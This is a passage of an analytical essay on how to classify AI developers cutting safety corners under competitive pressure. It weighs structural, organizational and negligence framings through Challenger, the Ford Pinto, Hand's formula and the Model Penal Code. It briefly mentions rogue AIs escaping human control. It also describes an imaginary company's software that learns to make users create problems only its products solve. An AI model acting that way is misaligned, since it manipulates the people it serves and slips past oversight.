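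Critics worry that the structural view draws attention away from the people who took the risk. Shah raised this worry in his exchange with Krueger. DeepMind's paper, of which he is the lead author, later described structural risks in its overview of risk areas as ones where "no single agent is at fault". The paper's formal definition uses a different condition, which is whether one person could have prevented the harm. That is a question about causes, and a developer can be at fault even if someone else would have caused the harm in its place.

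The worry matters in practice because developers find it convenient to believe that "if we don't do it, someone else will." The claim is hard to check, especially when a developer judges for itself how close its rivals are. If every developer reasons this way, their beliefs help create the race that each cites as an excuse.

Individuals also sometimes change the outcome under extreme pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a Soviet submarine near Cuba in October 1962. US warships were dropping depth charges to force it to the surface, and its crew, out of radio contact, did not know whether a world war had begun. The captain and the political officer agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla commander, happened to be on board and persuaded the captain to wait. If this account is right, Arkhipov may have prevented a nuclear war.

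Defenders of the structural view can accept the story and draw a different lesson from it, that a safety policy cannot rely on having someone like Arkhipov in every submarine or AI company. Hendrycks and colleagues say that any other submarine in those waters would have launched the torpedo, and they attribute humanity's survival to luck.

A structural explanation does not have to excuse anyone, and this is the best reply to the worry about blame. Suppose five factories each dump enough poison into a river to kill all its fish. No factory could save the fish by stopping alone, but all five are doing wrong. A court could fine each of them, which would also change their incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe similarly include legal liability among the ways to change structural pressures. For the same reason, Critch regards agent-focused and process-focused explanations as complementary, like chemistry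 and biology. One can ask both what a developer should have done and why so many others would have acted as it did.

This reply works as long as people ask both questions, but a company can still use the word "structural" to avoid the first.

### What the category excludes

The other objection is that the category may be too broad to be useful. If incentives are enough to make a risk structural, nearly every risk qualifies, because almost everyone who causes harm has some incentive for what they do. For example, a thief who steals an AI model wants money, and a tired engineer who skips a check wants to go home.

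Several sources give grounds for this objection. Kilian writes that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. Whittlestone and Clarke preferred to speak of a structural perspective partly because one can analyse any risk structurally. Kilian's three underlying forces (trust, power and incentives) are also hard to apply consistently. Kilian lists a company that bypasses safety standards because of market pressure as an example of trust, although incentives seem the more obvious choice. Kilian does say that the three are deeply interdependent.

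DeepMind's version has a related problem. Shah and colleagues group risks by whether they have similar remedies, but they describe structural risks as a much bigger category in which each risk often needs its own approach. The category therefore seems to hold whatever the other three leave out.

Defenders can answer by comparing how much the danger would fall if one actor changed its behaviour with how much it would fall if everyone's incentives changed, rather than asking whether incentives played a part. For example, a market might have five similar developers and a 10 percent chance of a serious accident each year. If one developer started testing properly, the chance might fall to 9 percent. If a rule made all five do so, it might fall to 3 percent, so the risk in this market is mostly structural. By this test, the theft is not structural if nobody else was trying to steal the model,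 and the skipped check is not structural if most of the engineer's colleagues would have done the check.

Under this stricter test, the category has vague edges but still excludes some cases, including some corner-cutting under competitive pressure. For example, a developer that is a year ahead of everyone else could run four more weeks of tests without losing its lead. If its managers feel the pressure of the race and skip the tests anyway, the resulting harm is not a structural risk, because a change in that one developer's behaviour would have removed most of the danger.

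## Third view: an organizational failure

If a developer a year ahead of its rivals skips a safety test, the cause must lie inside the company, for example in who sets the release date, who may object to it, and what happened to the last person who objected. People who call corner-cutting an organizational failure think these questions matter just as much when the rivals are close. Every company in a market faces competition, but only some have managers who will delay a launch after a bad test result.

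Organizational risk comes from an organization's culture, procedures and internal structure. Writers on AI borrowed the idea from the much older study of industrial disasters. They tend to treat organizational risk and competition as separate sources of danger, whereas many accident researchers think competition causes harm through its effects on organizations.

### Two headings for one failing

In their overview of catastrophic AI risks, Hendrycks and colleagues name four sources of risk and attribute each to a different kind of cause. Hendrycks's 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, keeps the same four and loosely matches each to a later chapter.

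| Source | Kind of cause | What goes wrong | Chapter in the textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Someone uses AI to cause large-scale harm | Governance |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Competition pushes rivals to deploy unsafe systems | Collective Action Problems |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | Complex systems and the organizations that build them have accidents | Safety Engineering |
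| Rogue AIs | Internal | People lose control of a system more intelligent than they are | Single-Agent Safety |

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss corner-cutting under competitive pressure as part of the AI race. They cite the Ford Pinto and the Boeing 737 MAX, and imagine similar pressures leading AI companies to cut corners. Their discussion of organizational risks, by contrast, starts with disasters in which they think competition played little or no part. These are the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, and a 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that killed at least 66 people.

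Hendrycks and colleagues therefore classify the same failure differently depending on whether there was a rival. At Bhopal, the company neglected maintenance and staff training as its profits fell, and they list the disaster under the race. At Sverdlovsk, the causes were a procedural failure and poor maintenance, but the state ran the laboratory, so they list it under organizations. To prevent a repeat of either disaster, an engineer would start with maintenance.

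This sorting also depends on knowing whether there was a rival, which is hard to say. The Sverdlovsk laboratory belonged to the Soviet military during the Cold War. Another of their examples of the need for a safety culture is the first atomic bomb test, which went ahead although a scientist had calculated that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The bomb's designers thought the calculation was probably wrong and kept checking it until the day of the test. But the Manhattan Project had begun as a race to build the bomb before Germany did, and the United States was still at war with Japan at the time of the test.

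Competition plays a part even in the story Hendrycks and colleagues tell about a weak safety culture. The chief risk officer of an imaginary AI company warns that its safeguards are not good enough for the next model. The other executives are unconcerned, and one of them mentions that competitors have done much less. The officer gives in. After a hacker misuses the model, the officer asks to delay the next one, loses the argument again and resigns. A non-disparagement agreement keeps the public from hearing about it. Terrorists then use the new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

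In this story, competition weakens safety only because the rivals' low standards make the company feel careful by comparison. Nobody worries about losing customers, so the same thing could happen to a company that was far ahead.

Hendrycks and colleagues do recognize that the two sources mix. In discussing how the four are connected, they describe a company that spends less on information security because of a race. One of its AI systems leaks, and someone with malicious intent gets hold of it. In another example, a race and poor organizational safety together lead researchers to mistake advances in capability for advances in safety, which speeds up development and intensifies the race. Here the race causes harm by affecting what happens inside the organization, but they don't give this combination its own heading.

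They may also have put it under the wrong heading. Their conclusion calls the four causes "proximate", which normally means closest to the harm. When a race leads managers to cancel a test, the managers' decision is closer to the harm than the race is, so by that standard the harm belongs with organizational risks. Their choice may be partly practical. Several of their remedies for the race, such as regulation and international agreements, bind all competitors at once, while a company could adopt most of their organizational remedies alone.

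The textbook keeps the same division, though Hendrycks adds that the sources and chapters match imperfectly because many of the risks cut across them. But he also writes that AI developers need a robust safety culture so that they do not put profit ahead of safety. If a safety culture is partly meant to resist commercial pressure, it is hard to judge the culture without knowing how strong the pressure was.

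### Accidents that need no race

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known reason to think disasters can happen without competition. *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that accidents are inevitable, and in that sense normal, in complex systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee. At Three Mile Island, for example, a maintenance tag covered the indicator lights for valves in the emergency water supply, so the operators did not notice that a critical valve was closed. The same thing could have happened at a company under no time pressure.

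For that reason, Perrow's theory is of limited help with corner-cutting, where someone did know of the danger. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) is an article on what AI developers could learn from past disasters. Its authors draw on Perrow but agree with Leveson that disasters are rarely freak events. They argue that the hazards at Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Bhopal and elsewhere were well known beforehand, but people failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. This is too sweeping. They also write that designers who had foreseen such a failure would probably have designed it out, and the two claims can hardly both be true of the same accident.

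One of Kroll and colleagues' own examples shows that an organization can fail without cutting corners. The developers of a model that allocated extra health care used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias but still missed it. They chose a bad measure, but by this account they did not skip a check they knew they needed.

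James Reason, a British psychologist, was more interested in how an organization's defences fail together. He distinguished the active failures of people at the front line from latent conditions, such as understaffing or poor training, that managers and designers had created earlier. In Tempe, the operator's phone was an active failure and the missing second operator was a latent condition. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, each layer of defence is a slice with holes, and harm gets through only when the holes line up. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the same layered approach for AI, with layers that include a safety culture, information security, and red teaming, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its flaws.

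The model is most reassuring if the holes are unrelated. Suppose a developer has four layers of defence that each miss a certain danger one time in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all four miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. But a single decision to launch early can weaken every layer by giving the red team, security staff and reviewers less time. If each layer now misses the danger three times in ten, the chance that all four miss it rises to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 81 in 10,000.

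Kroll and colleagues similarly object that the model assumes failures are random, when they depend on how the system is structured. This is a fair criticism of the Swiss cheese image but less fair as a criticism of Reason's account, in which latent conditions come from decisions made higher up.

Other researchers have studied what they call high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous systems such as nuclear reactors, aircraft carriers and air traffic control but rarely have disasters. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, these organizations are preoccupied with failure. They study near misses, encourage staff to report every mistake, and look for possible failures that have not happened yet.

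These cases are good evidence that organization matters, because we would expect more disasters from the technology alone. They are much weaker evidence that a good organization can stay safe under competitive pressure. A navy does not lose customers when a carrier suspends flying for a day, and no rival offers to guide the same aircraft for less. An AI developer could copy all of these practices and still lack the protection from competition that may have made them possible.

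### Drifting towards the boundary

Leveson's explanation of how organizations drift towards accidents does include competition. The explanation comes from Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), which starts from the fact that no rulebook fully determines how people do their jobs. Three boundaries limit the freedom this leaves them. If they cross the first, the organization fails economically, and if they cross the second, the workload becomes unacceptable. The third is the boundary of safe operation, and crossing it may cause an accident.

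Within these boundaries, people keep trying small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas. But managers favour the variations that save money, which moves the work away from economic failure, and staff favour those that save effort, which moves it away from overload. Both preferences push the work towards the boundary of safe operation.

People often cannot tell how close they are to that boundary. A well-designed system has several defences, so weakening one has no visible effect. One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had reduced the ship's stability. Operations managers had also put the crew under time pressure and transferred the ship to the Zeebrugge route, which changed the docking procedure. Each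 group was trying to do its own job efficiently.

The same thing could happen to safety testing. Suppose an AI developer tests each new model for 12 weeks, and that testing for less than six would be dangerous, although nobody knows this. When a rival announces a launch, the developer tests its next model for 11 weeks and nothing goes wrong. Eleven weeks becomes the normal period, and for the following model a manager asks to cut one more week. After seven such cuts, the developer tests for five weeks. No one proposed cutting the tests by more than half, and each manager could point to a recent model that had been tested for only slightly longer without problems.

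If a safety team won back half a week each time, testing would still fall below six weeks, but at the thirteenth launch instead of the seventh. The team would have to win back the whole week every time to stop the drift. Rasmussen makes the same point about campaigns for a better safety culture, which he describes as a force against this kind of drift. They work only while they continue, so the struggle for a good safety culture "will never end".

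He prefers to make the boundary visible and teach people how to work near it. Simply adding a safety margin is less reliable because people tend to use it up, as when drivers compensate for better brakes by driving less carefully. But AI developers often cannot say where the boundary is. Nobody can yet calculate how many weeks of testing make a new model safe in the way an engineer can calculate how much weight makes a ferry unstable.

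Competition can weaken an organization's external defences against the drift as well as its internal ones. Rasmussen writes that in the depressed shipping market of the 1980s, competition neutralized both the insurers and the national authorities that should have kept shipowners in check.

Rasmussen built his model from case histories, but he sometimes attributes more to competition than they support. He lists Chernobyl with Bhopal and Zeebrugge as the result of competitive pressure to cut costs, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues use Chernobyl to show that disasters happen without such pressure. They are right that a Soviet power station had no competitors, but a state enterprise can still be under pressure to meet budgets and targets. Rasmussen's mechanism needs only pressure to save money or effort, and competition is one of several possible sources.

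### Where Challenger's schedule came from

Hendrycks and colleagues use Challenger as their main example of an organizational disaster. The space shuttle broke apart about 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing everyone on board, after a joint in one of its booster rockets failed to contain the burning gases. They write that the mission went ahead "despite the absence of competitive pressure", since the space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded by then. They blame a culture that had come to put the pace of launches ahead of safety, but they don't ask why NASA, the US space agency, was trying to launch so often.

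According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), an early plan called for one shuttle flight a week. By 1985, NASA had lowered its target to 24 flights a year by 1990. But the nine flights of 1985 were already a strain, and the Commission doubted that NASA could have managed the 15 it had scheduled for 1986. Many contractor employees at the Kennedy Space Center had worked 72 hours a week or more. On 6 January 1986, about three weeks before the disaster, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before another shuttle's planned liftoff.

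NASA needed so many flights because it had promised that the shuttle would make access to space routine and economical, and the cost per flight depended on how often the shuttle flew. If a fleet cost $2.4 billion a year to run regardless of how often it flew (an invented figure), each flight would cost about $267 million at nine flights a year and $100 million at 24.

Commercial customers added to the strain. When one satellite owner asked to move its Westar satellite to a later flight, the payloads of four missions changed, including Challenger's last. NASA generally agreed to such requests and never imposed the penalties available to it. This could reflect anxiety about losing customers, but it also fits what the Commission called NASA's "can-do" attitude. NASA also created some of its own workload by proposing a spectacular mission to retrieve two stranded satellites.

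Congress also investigated, and its conclusions come closer to describing competition. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that the drive for 24 flights a year had directly contributed to unsafe launches. The committee also thought that NASA's attempt to become a "quasicompetitive business operation" had shifted its priorities from safety towards productivity. It accepted that Congress and the administration had helped create the pressure, partly by making "internationally competitive flight costs" a near-term objective. This admission carries some weight because the committee was criticizing itself as well as NASA.

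The committee did not name the international competitor in these conclusions, but the obvious one was Ariane, a European rocket that also launched commercial satellites. NASA and its overseers therefore had a reason to care about a rival's prices, even if they no longer feared a Soviet triumph. Nobody has shown, though, how much of the flight schedule was due to Ariane. Without Ariane, NASA would still have had to justify the shuttle to Congress, and it might have promised just as many flights.

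Hendrycks and colleagues are right that there was no competition if the word means only the space race. But when people talk about competition between AI companies, they usually include the prospect of losing customers or funding to a rival, and competition in that sense did exist. Pressure to launch was strong, whatever its source.

### What the managers knew

Outside pressure does not explain why NASA kept flying with a joint it knew had problems. The two inquiries explain this differently, and whether Challenger was corner-cutting at all depends on which explanation is right.

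On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, told NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in a teleconference that they were worried the cold would affect the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints. Marshall's managers reacted badly, and Thiokol's managers then recommended launching. Marshall did not pass the engineers' concerns on to more senior officials. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and that there was none on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown. Unlike Uber's self-driving unit, which had no safety manager when its car killed Elaine Herzberg, NASA had safety staff but left them out of these discussions.

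The Commission concluded that the decision-making process was flawed and put much of the blame on poor communication and management at Marshall. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says this interpretation has dominated later accounts because journalists and academics relied on the Commission's evidence. If the senior officials never heard about the cold, they made a bad decision without the relevant information but did not knowingly skip a safeguard. Marshall's managers may have knowingly skipped one.

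The House Committee on Science and Technology rejected poor communication as the underlying problem. It found that information about the faulty joints had reached every level of shuttle management, and that engineers had recognized the problem early enough for NASA to replace the joints before the accident. Instead, NASA kept flying while it followed a 27-month programme of corrections. On this account, NASA cut corners by delaying a safety measure that it knew about and could have carried out, in order to keep to its schedule and save money. But the committee also found that managers had failed to understand or fully accept how serious the problem was.

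The sociologist Diane Vaughan starts from that qualification. She spent years studying the launch decision and later wrote most of a chapter on NASA's culture for the inquiry into the loss of another shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. She used the term "the normalization of deviance" for the process by which, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a volume of NASA history, explains, people at NASA gradually came to regard an anomaly as normal. For Challenger the anomaly was the behaviour of the O-rings in cold weather, and for Columbia it was the foam that repeatedly broke off the external fuel tank and hit the wing.

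Success makes this process easier. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch without losing a crew. If the true chance of disaster had been 4 percent per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 0.96^24, or about 38 percent. Even a very dangerous shuttle therefore had a substantial chance of achieving that record, and managers who took it as proof of safety were reading too much into it. The House committee admitted to having made the same mistake.

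Vaughan's explanation is organizational, but it includes outside pressure. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, the culture she described combined obedience to hierarchy and rules with production pressures and demands for businesslike efficiency. Political and commercial demands had become part of how NASA's managers judged risk. Her account also helps explain how managers could follow the rules and still make a disastrous decision. The House committee found that Challenger's formal flight readiness review had followed established procedure, although it thought that a senior Marshall manager may have broken policy by not reporting the teleconference.

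### Pressure and organization together

The Columbia disaster partly supports the organizational view. It happened seventeen years after Challenger and involved a different technical fault, but NASA's culture had persisted. Replacing a few careless managers would probably not have prevented either disaster. But NASA also still depended on Congress for money and had flights to deliver, so the comparison cannot show how much was due to the culture and how much to the pressure that sustained it.

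More evidence would help, but it might not let us assign each cause a share. This table uses invented figures for the chance that a developer skips an important test.

| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Good safety culture | 10% | 30% |
| Poor safety culture | 20% | 80% |

A developer with a poor culture in a strongly competitive market has an 80 percent chance of skipping the test. Improving its culture alone would reduce this by 50 percentage points, and weakening the competition alone would reduce it by 60. The reductions add up to 110 points, more than the whole risk, because each cause raises the risk more when the other is present. This supports Whittlestone and Clarke's advice to compare remedies rather than assign each cause a share of the risk.

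In a market like this one, the harm is both a structural risk and an organizational failure. The organizational view matters if companies under the same pressure behave very differently, as in the right-hand column. If a good culture reduced the risk only from 80 to 75 percent, the view would add little, and people who wanted to reduce the danger would do better to work on the competitive pressure.

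Kroll and colleagues go further and count institutional incentives and political and economic forces, including competition, as part of an "AI system", alongside the data, the models and the people who review them. This rightly prevents a developer from calling its product safe just because the model did well on a benchmark. But such a broad definition makes it harder to say who should change what, because it combines things a company's safety manager can change, such as its review process, with things she can do very little about, such as its rivals' behavior.

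Organizational remedies also take time and money. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior roles for safety staff and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who are pathologically critical. Hendrycks and colleagues want a chief risk officer, an internal audit team that reports to the board, and at least 30 percent of research scientists working on safety. By their argument about the AI race, a company that did all this might fall behind one that did not. Some of the remedies take little of either, such as inviting the safety staff to the meeting. Others would need protection from the competition that made them necessary. The officer in Hendrycks and colleagues' story illustrates what happens when a safety role comes with a title but no power to delay a launch.

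After Challenger, the House committee wanted to change both the organization and the pressure on it. It supported reforms of NASA's safety programme and told NASA and Congress never again to set goals that push the system beyond its safe limits. It also welcomed NASA's decision to postpone the next launch until after June 1987, because this took some pressure off the people preparing the hardware. Congress could reduce the pressure on NASA because it controlled the budget and had helped to set the goals. A company's board cannot make competitors wait, even if it gives its own staff more time.

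## Fourth view: reckless or negligent risk-taking

The law recognizes recklessness and negligence as categories between intended and accidental harm. On the fourth view, discussions of AI risk lack such a category, and most corner-cutting belongs in it, as when a board knows its staff need more time and launches anyway. Seb Farquhar, an AI safety researcher, placed negligent but unintended events between accident and misuse, and took Krueger to be saying that they might account for much, perhaps most, of the existential risk from AI.

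### Grades of fault

Krueger's post includes a slide on legal notions of culpability, and a comment under Whittlestone's post lists five grades of it. The highest is intent, which the comment roughly equates with misuse. Next come oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect), negligence (a chance one should have known about) and accident (a side effect one could not have been expected to know about).

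The list largely matches the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute whose four grades of culpability dominate American criminal law.

| Grade in the list | Grade in the Code | What the Code requires when someone causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Purposely | Causing the harm is the person's conscious object |
| Oblique intent | Knowingly | The person is aware that the harm is practically certain |
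| Recklessness | Recklessly | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it |
| Negligence | Negligently | The person should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it |
| Accident | None | Usually no crime |

The Code defines recklessness more narrowly than the list does. Every carmaker knows its cars might kill people, so every carmaker would be reckless by the list's definition. Under the Code, the risk must also be substantial and unjustifiable, and ignoring it must be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. Criminal negligence has a similar threshold, although an ordinary lack of care is usually enough in a civil lawsuit. If a developer knowingly takes a small and well-justified risk, its conduct therefore fits neither the Code's definition of recklessness nor the list's definition of an accident.

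In a race, whether risk-taking is reckless or negligent depends largely on whether the risk is "unjustifiable". Under the Code, courts consider the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances known to the person, but the Code does not settle whether a rival's imminent launch can justify a risk to strangers.

What the developer knew also matters, because someone who cuts a corner knows about the safety measure but not necessarily about the danger. Suppose three managers each cancel the last four weeks of testing for an AI agent that will run a power grid. The first has read an engineer's estimate that the agent has a one in ten chance of blacking out a city, so she is probably reckless. The second assumes that this agent is like the previous one, which passed, so he may be negligent. The third suspects that the agent has a serious fault and would rather not find out. The Code's rule for people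 like him is that when an offence requires knowledge of a fact, being aware of a high probability that it is true is enough, unless the person actually believes it is false.

This is why Robbie Miller's email to Uber's managers matters so much on the fourth view. Before reading it, a manager might have been merely negligent about the unit's frequent accidents and poorly trained operators, but afterwards that manager would find it harder to claim ignorance.

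### Wilful indifference

Critch and Russell (2023) apply a similar idea to AI risks in *TASRA*, short for "a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI". They classify harm by accountability, using a series of questions about the people who created the technology.

| Question, in order | Type of risk if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is a unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
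| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference |
| Are they mainly acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponization |

If every answer is yes, the harm is state weaponization, the sixth type. Critch and Russell borrowed the method from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to make sure they have covered every way a system could fail. Every societal-scale harm from AI fits somewhere in the scheme. They admit that covering every harm does not by itself make the scheme useful, since one could also sort all harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month.

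Only one of TASRA's five questions is about whether someone intended harm, though *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes TASRA as based on intent. Two other questions are about what the creators expected, and these matter more for corner-cutting.

Critch and Russell illustrate wilful indifference with an imaginary company, X-corp, whose software automatically tries changes to attract more users. The software learns to make users create problems for one another that only X-corp's products can solve. Some employees complain that nobody is checking whether users benefit, but it never seems like a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. Outside auditors find no conclusive evidence of wrongdoing because the software is too opaque, and no regulation requires X-corp to make it intelligible. Critch and Russell conclude that safe methods must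 become industry standards that companies cannot ignore, and that AI systems must be easier to interpret.

The first two questions are easy to answer for a rushed release by a single company, because the company built the system and hopes it will have a large impact. The classification therefore depends on the third question. If the managers believed the engineer's estimate of a one in ten chance of a blackout, they expected a substantial risk, and the release is a case of wilful indifference. If they had convinced themselves that the system was safe, the release counts as "worse than expected".

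This is a serious gap in a taxonomy of accountability. The third question is about what the creators expect, not what they should have known, so it puts negligent developers in the same box as developers who took every reasonable precaution. A company could even move into the more innocent box by asking its engineers fewer questions. The fourth box is also broader than its name, since it includes developers who are not indifferent. A developer that worries constantly about the danger but launches because it thinks a rival would be worse still belongs there, because it expects a substantial risk and does not intend harm.

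Competition appears mainly in the first type. One example is another version of Critch's story about companies that gradually hand their operations to AI. No single group is primarily accountable, so the classification stops at the first question and doesn't cover what each company expected, although several may have been reckless.

### The price of a delay

Deciding whether a risk was justified means comparing it with the burden of avoiding it. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a way to do this in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Under Hand's formula, a firm has a duty to take a precaution if the burden of taking it (*B*) is less than the probability of harm (*P*) times the size of the loss (*L*), or *B* < *P* × *L*.

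Suppose that delaying a release would cost a developer $50 million and remove a 2 percent chance of a $4 billion loss to the public. The expected loss is 0.02 × $4 billion, or $80 million. That is more than the delay costs, so the developer is negligent if it does not wait.

Suppose the delay would also cost the developer $200 million in sales lost to a rival. If those sales count as part of the burden, the burden rises to $250 million, and the developer no longer has to wait. Competition would then make a negligent release reasonable without making the product any safer.

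One problem with this is that sales are not profit. If serving those customers would have cost $120 million, the developer loses only $80 million in profit. The burden would then be $130 million, still more than the expected harm.

A deeper problem is that the rival gains most of what the developer loses. If the formula is meant to prevent precautions that cost society more than they save, a sale that moves from one company to another is mostly not a cost. Real losses should count, such as customers having to wait or getting a worse product from the rival. But if those losses came to $20 million, the burden would be $70 million, and the formula would still require the developer to delay.

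A good reason not to count the lost sales as a burden is that a developer's excuse for launching early depends on its rival's carelessness. The developer might argue that no reasonable company would give up $250 million to prevent $80 million of expected harm to other people. Suppose two developers face these figures and both launch early for that reason. Neither takes sales from the other, and together they save $100 million and impose $160 million of expected harm on the public. If both had waited, neither would have lost sales to the other.

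But competition can legitimately affect the other side of the formula. If the rival's product is equally dangerous and would cause half of the harm that the delay was meant to prevent, the delay removes only 1 percentage point of risk, which is worth $40 million, less than the delay costs. A court might not accept this argument, because it would be judging the harm from the defendant's own product, but the argument matters for whether one developer's caution will protect the public.

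The formula also needs a probability. The original example assumes a 2 percent chance of harm, and the answer changes if the chance is below 1.25 percent. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely. The formula works better for familiar products, where engineers can run crash tests and count deaths.

### When everyone is careless

A developer that cannot use its rivals' gains as an excuse might instead argue that it tested as much as they did. Hand had rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. With working radio receivers, the crews would have heard weather warnings in time to seek shelter, but tug owners did not generally supply receivers. The court held the owner responsible anyway. Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but he thought a whole industry could be too slow to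 adopt an available safeguard, so the courts had the final say on how much care was necessary.

Under *The T.J. Hooper*, an industry's custom is evidence of what is reasonable but does not settle the matter. This rule is especially important in a race. If every AI developer cuts its tests from eight weeks to four, four weeks becomes the industry custom, and a rule that excused customary conduct would excuse them all.

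### The Ford Pinto

The best-known example of a company knowingly selling a dangerous product is Ford's sale of the Pinto, a small car from the 1970s. On 28 May 1972, a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour. The Pinto burst into flames. Its driver, Lilly Gray, died a few days later, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe, disfiguring burns.

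The usual account of what Ford knew comes from the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). Ford wanted a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The Pinto was a "rush project" in which styling came before engineering more than usual. The styling required the fuel tank to go behind the rear axle, with only nine or ten inches of space to absorb a crash. In Ford's own tests, impacts at 21 miles per hour punctured the tank, and the car could not meet a 20-mile-per-hour standard that the federal government had proposed but not yet adopted.

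Ford could have put a shield in front of the tank for $2.35 per car, and a $15.30 package of changes would have made the tank safe in a collision like the one that killed Gray. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had been in charge of crash testing, testified that senior managers knew about the danger and the possible remedies but went ahead without them to save money. In April 1971, managers discussed a report that recommended saving $10.9 million by waiting until 1976 to add protective linings or shields to the tanks of several Ford models.

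The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.8 million in compensation (about $2.5 million after deducting what others had already paid him) and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the reduced award. It also upheld $559,680 in compensation for Gray's family.

To award punitive damages, the jury had to find that Ford had acted with "malice", which did not require an intent to hurt anyone. The California Supreme Court had already decided that drunk driving could be malicious if the driver consciously disregarded its probable dangerous consequences. This is close to what the Model Penal Code calls recklessness. Ford objected to the trial judge's instruction to consider "possible" results, arguing that a safer design is almost always possible, so nearly any design decision could seem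 malicious. The California Court of Appeal agreed that "probable" would have been more accurate, but thought the wording had not affected the verdict. Ford's objection applies equally to the list's definition of recklessness as a known chance of harm.

None of these findings required proof that Ford had hurried because of a rival. For that reason, fault is easier to establish than a structural cause, but the verdict provides little evidence of how much competition contributed.

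### What Schwartz corrected

The appeal court had to resolve conflicts in the evidence in favour of the people who had won at trial, so its account is not a neutral history. In a 1991 law review article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, Gary Schwartz challenged the popular story that the Pinto was a uniquely deadly firetrap, which Ford sold after calculating that paying victims would be cheaper than fixing the car. Schwartz found that the famous memo behind this claim was an analysis Ford had written for federal regulators. It covered rollovers in American cars generally and did not consider the cost of lawsuits. According to WardsAuto, a trade publication whose columnist had repeated the story and had to correct it, the article also showed that deaths in Pinto rear-end explosions did not run into the thousands.

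*Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a paper on legal and moral blame, reports several of Schwartz's figures. The Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire per year for every million cars on the road, compared with 7.3 for small cars in general and 6.8 for all vehicles. In 1975 and 1976, its overall death rate was slightly below the average for subcompact cars. Its notoriously flimsy bumper was not unusual either. A prosecution witness in a later criminal trial compared it with the bumpers of three other small cars and said "they were all bad".

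But the Pinto did worse in the kind of accident that killed Gray. In another set of figures, covering 1975 to 1980, its death rate in rear-end collisions with fire was about 22 percent higher than that of comparable cars (2.74 against 2.24). This comparison is also flawed, because the other cars included the Volkswagen Beetle, whose fuel tank was not at the back, and some of the later Pintos had improved tanks. The Chevrolet Vega, a rival car, passed crash tests that the Pinto had failed.

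Schwartz's correction therefore weakens the claim that Ford was exceptionally wicked more than the claim that it was at fault. A car can be about as safe overall as its competitors and still lack a cheap part that would have saved someone's life. After *The T.J. Hooper*, showing that competitors were just as bad is a weak defence.

The case also shows that people are uneasy about the kind of calculation Hand's formula requires. The appeal court condemned Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". Yet two weeks before the case went to the jury, California's highest court had accepted that a manufacturer could defend a design by showing that its benefits outweighed its risks. Schwartz believed that many companies were reluctant to use this defence because jurors found such reasoning unconscionable. If he was right, the law may discourage companies from writing down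 their estimates of risk, although a company that never estimates its risks is less likely to notice when they are too high.

### Feelings, politics and states

AI researchers can be at fault even if, as Rob Bensinger points out, they do not feel reckless. Someone can be negligent without noticing a risk, and recklessness requires only awareness of the risk, not a feeling of guilt. Bensinger's point is still a good reason not to use "recklessness risk" as a slogan.

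The harder case is a manager who wants to launch and talks herself into believing that a bad test result was a fluke. She no longer thinks there is a substantial risk, so she may not be reckless under the Model Penal Code. In *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability*, Antill compares the Code with an approach common among philosophers, on which culpability depends on how well people's reasoning responds to the reasons they have. On that approach, the manager's self-deception could count against her. The approach fits corner-cutting better than the Code does, because competition can distort what people believe as well as what they are willing to risk.

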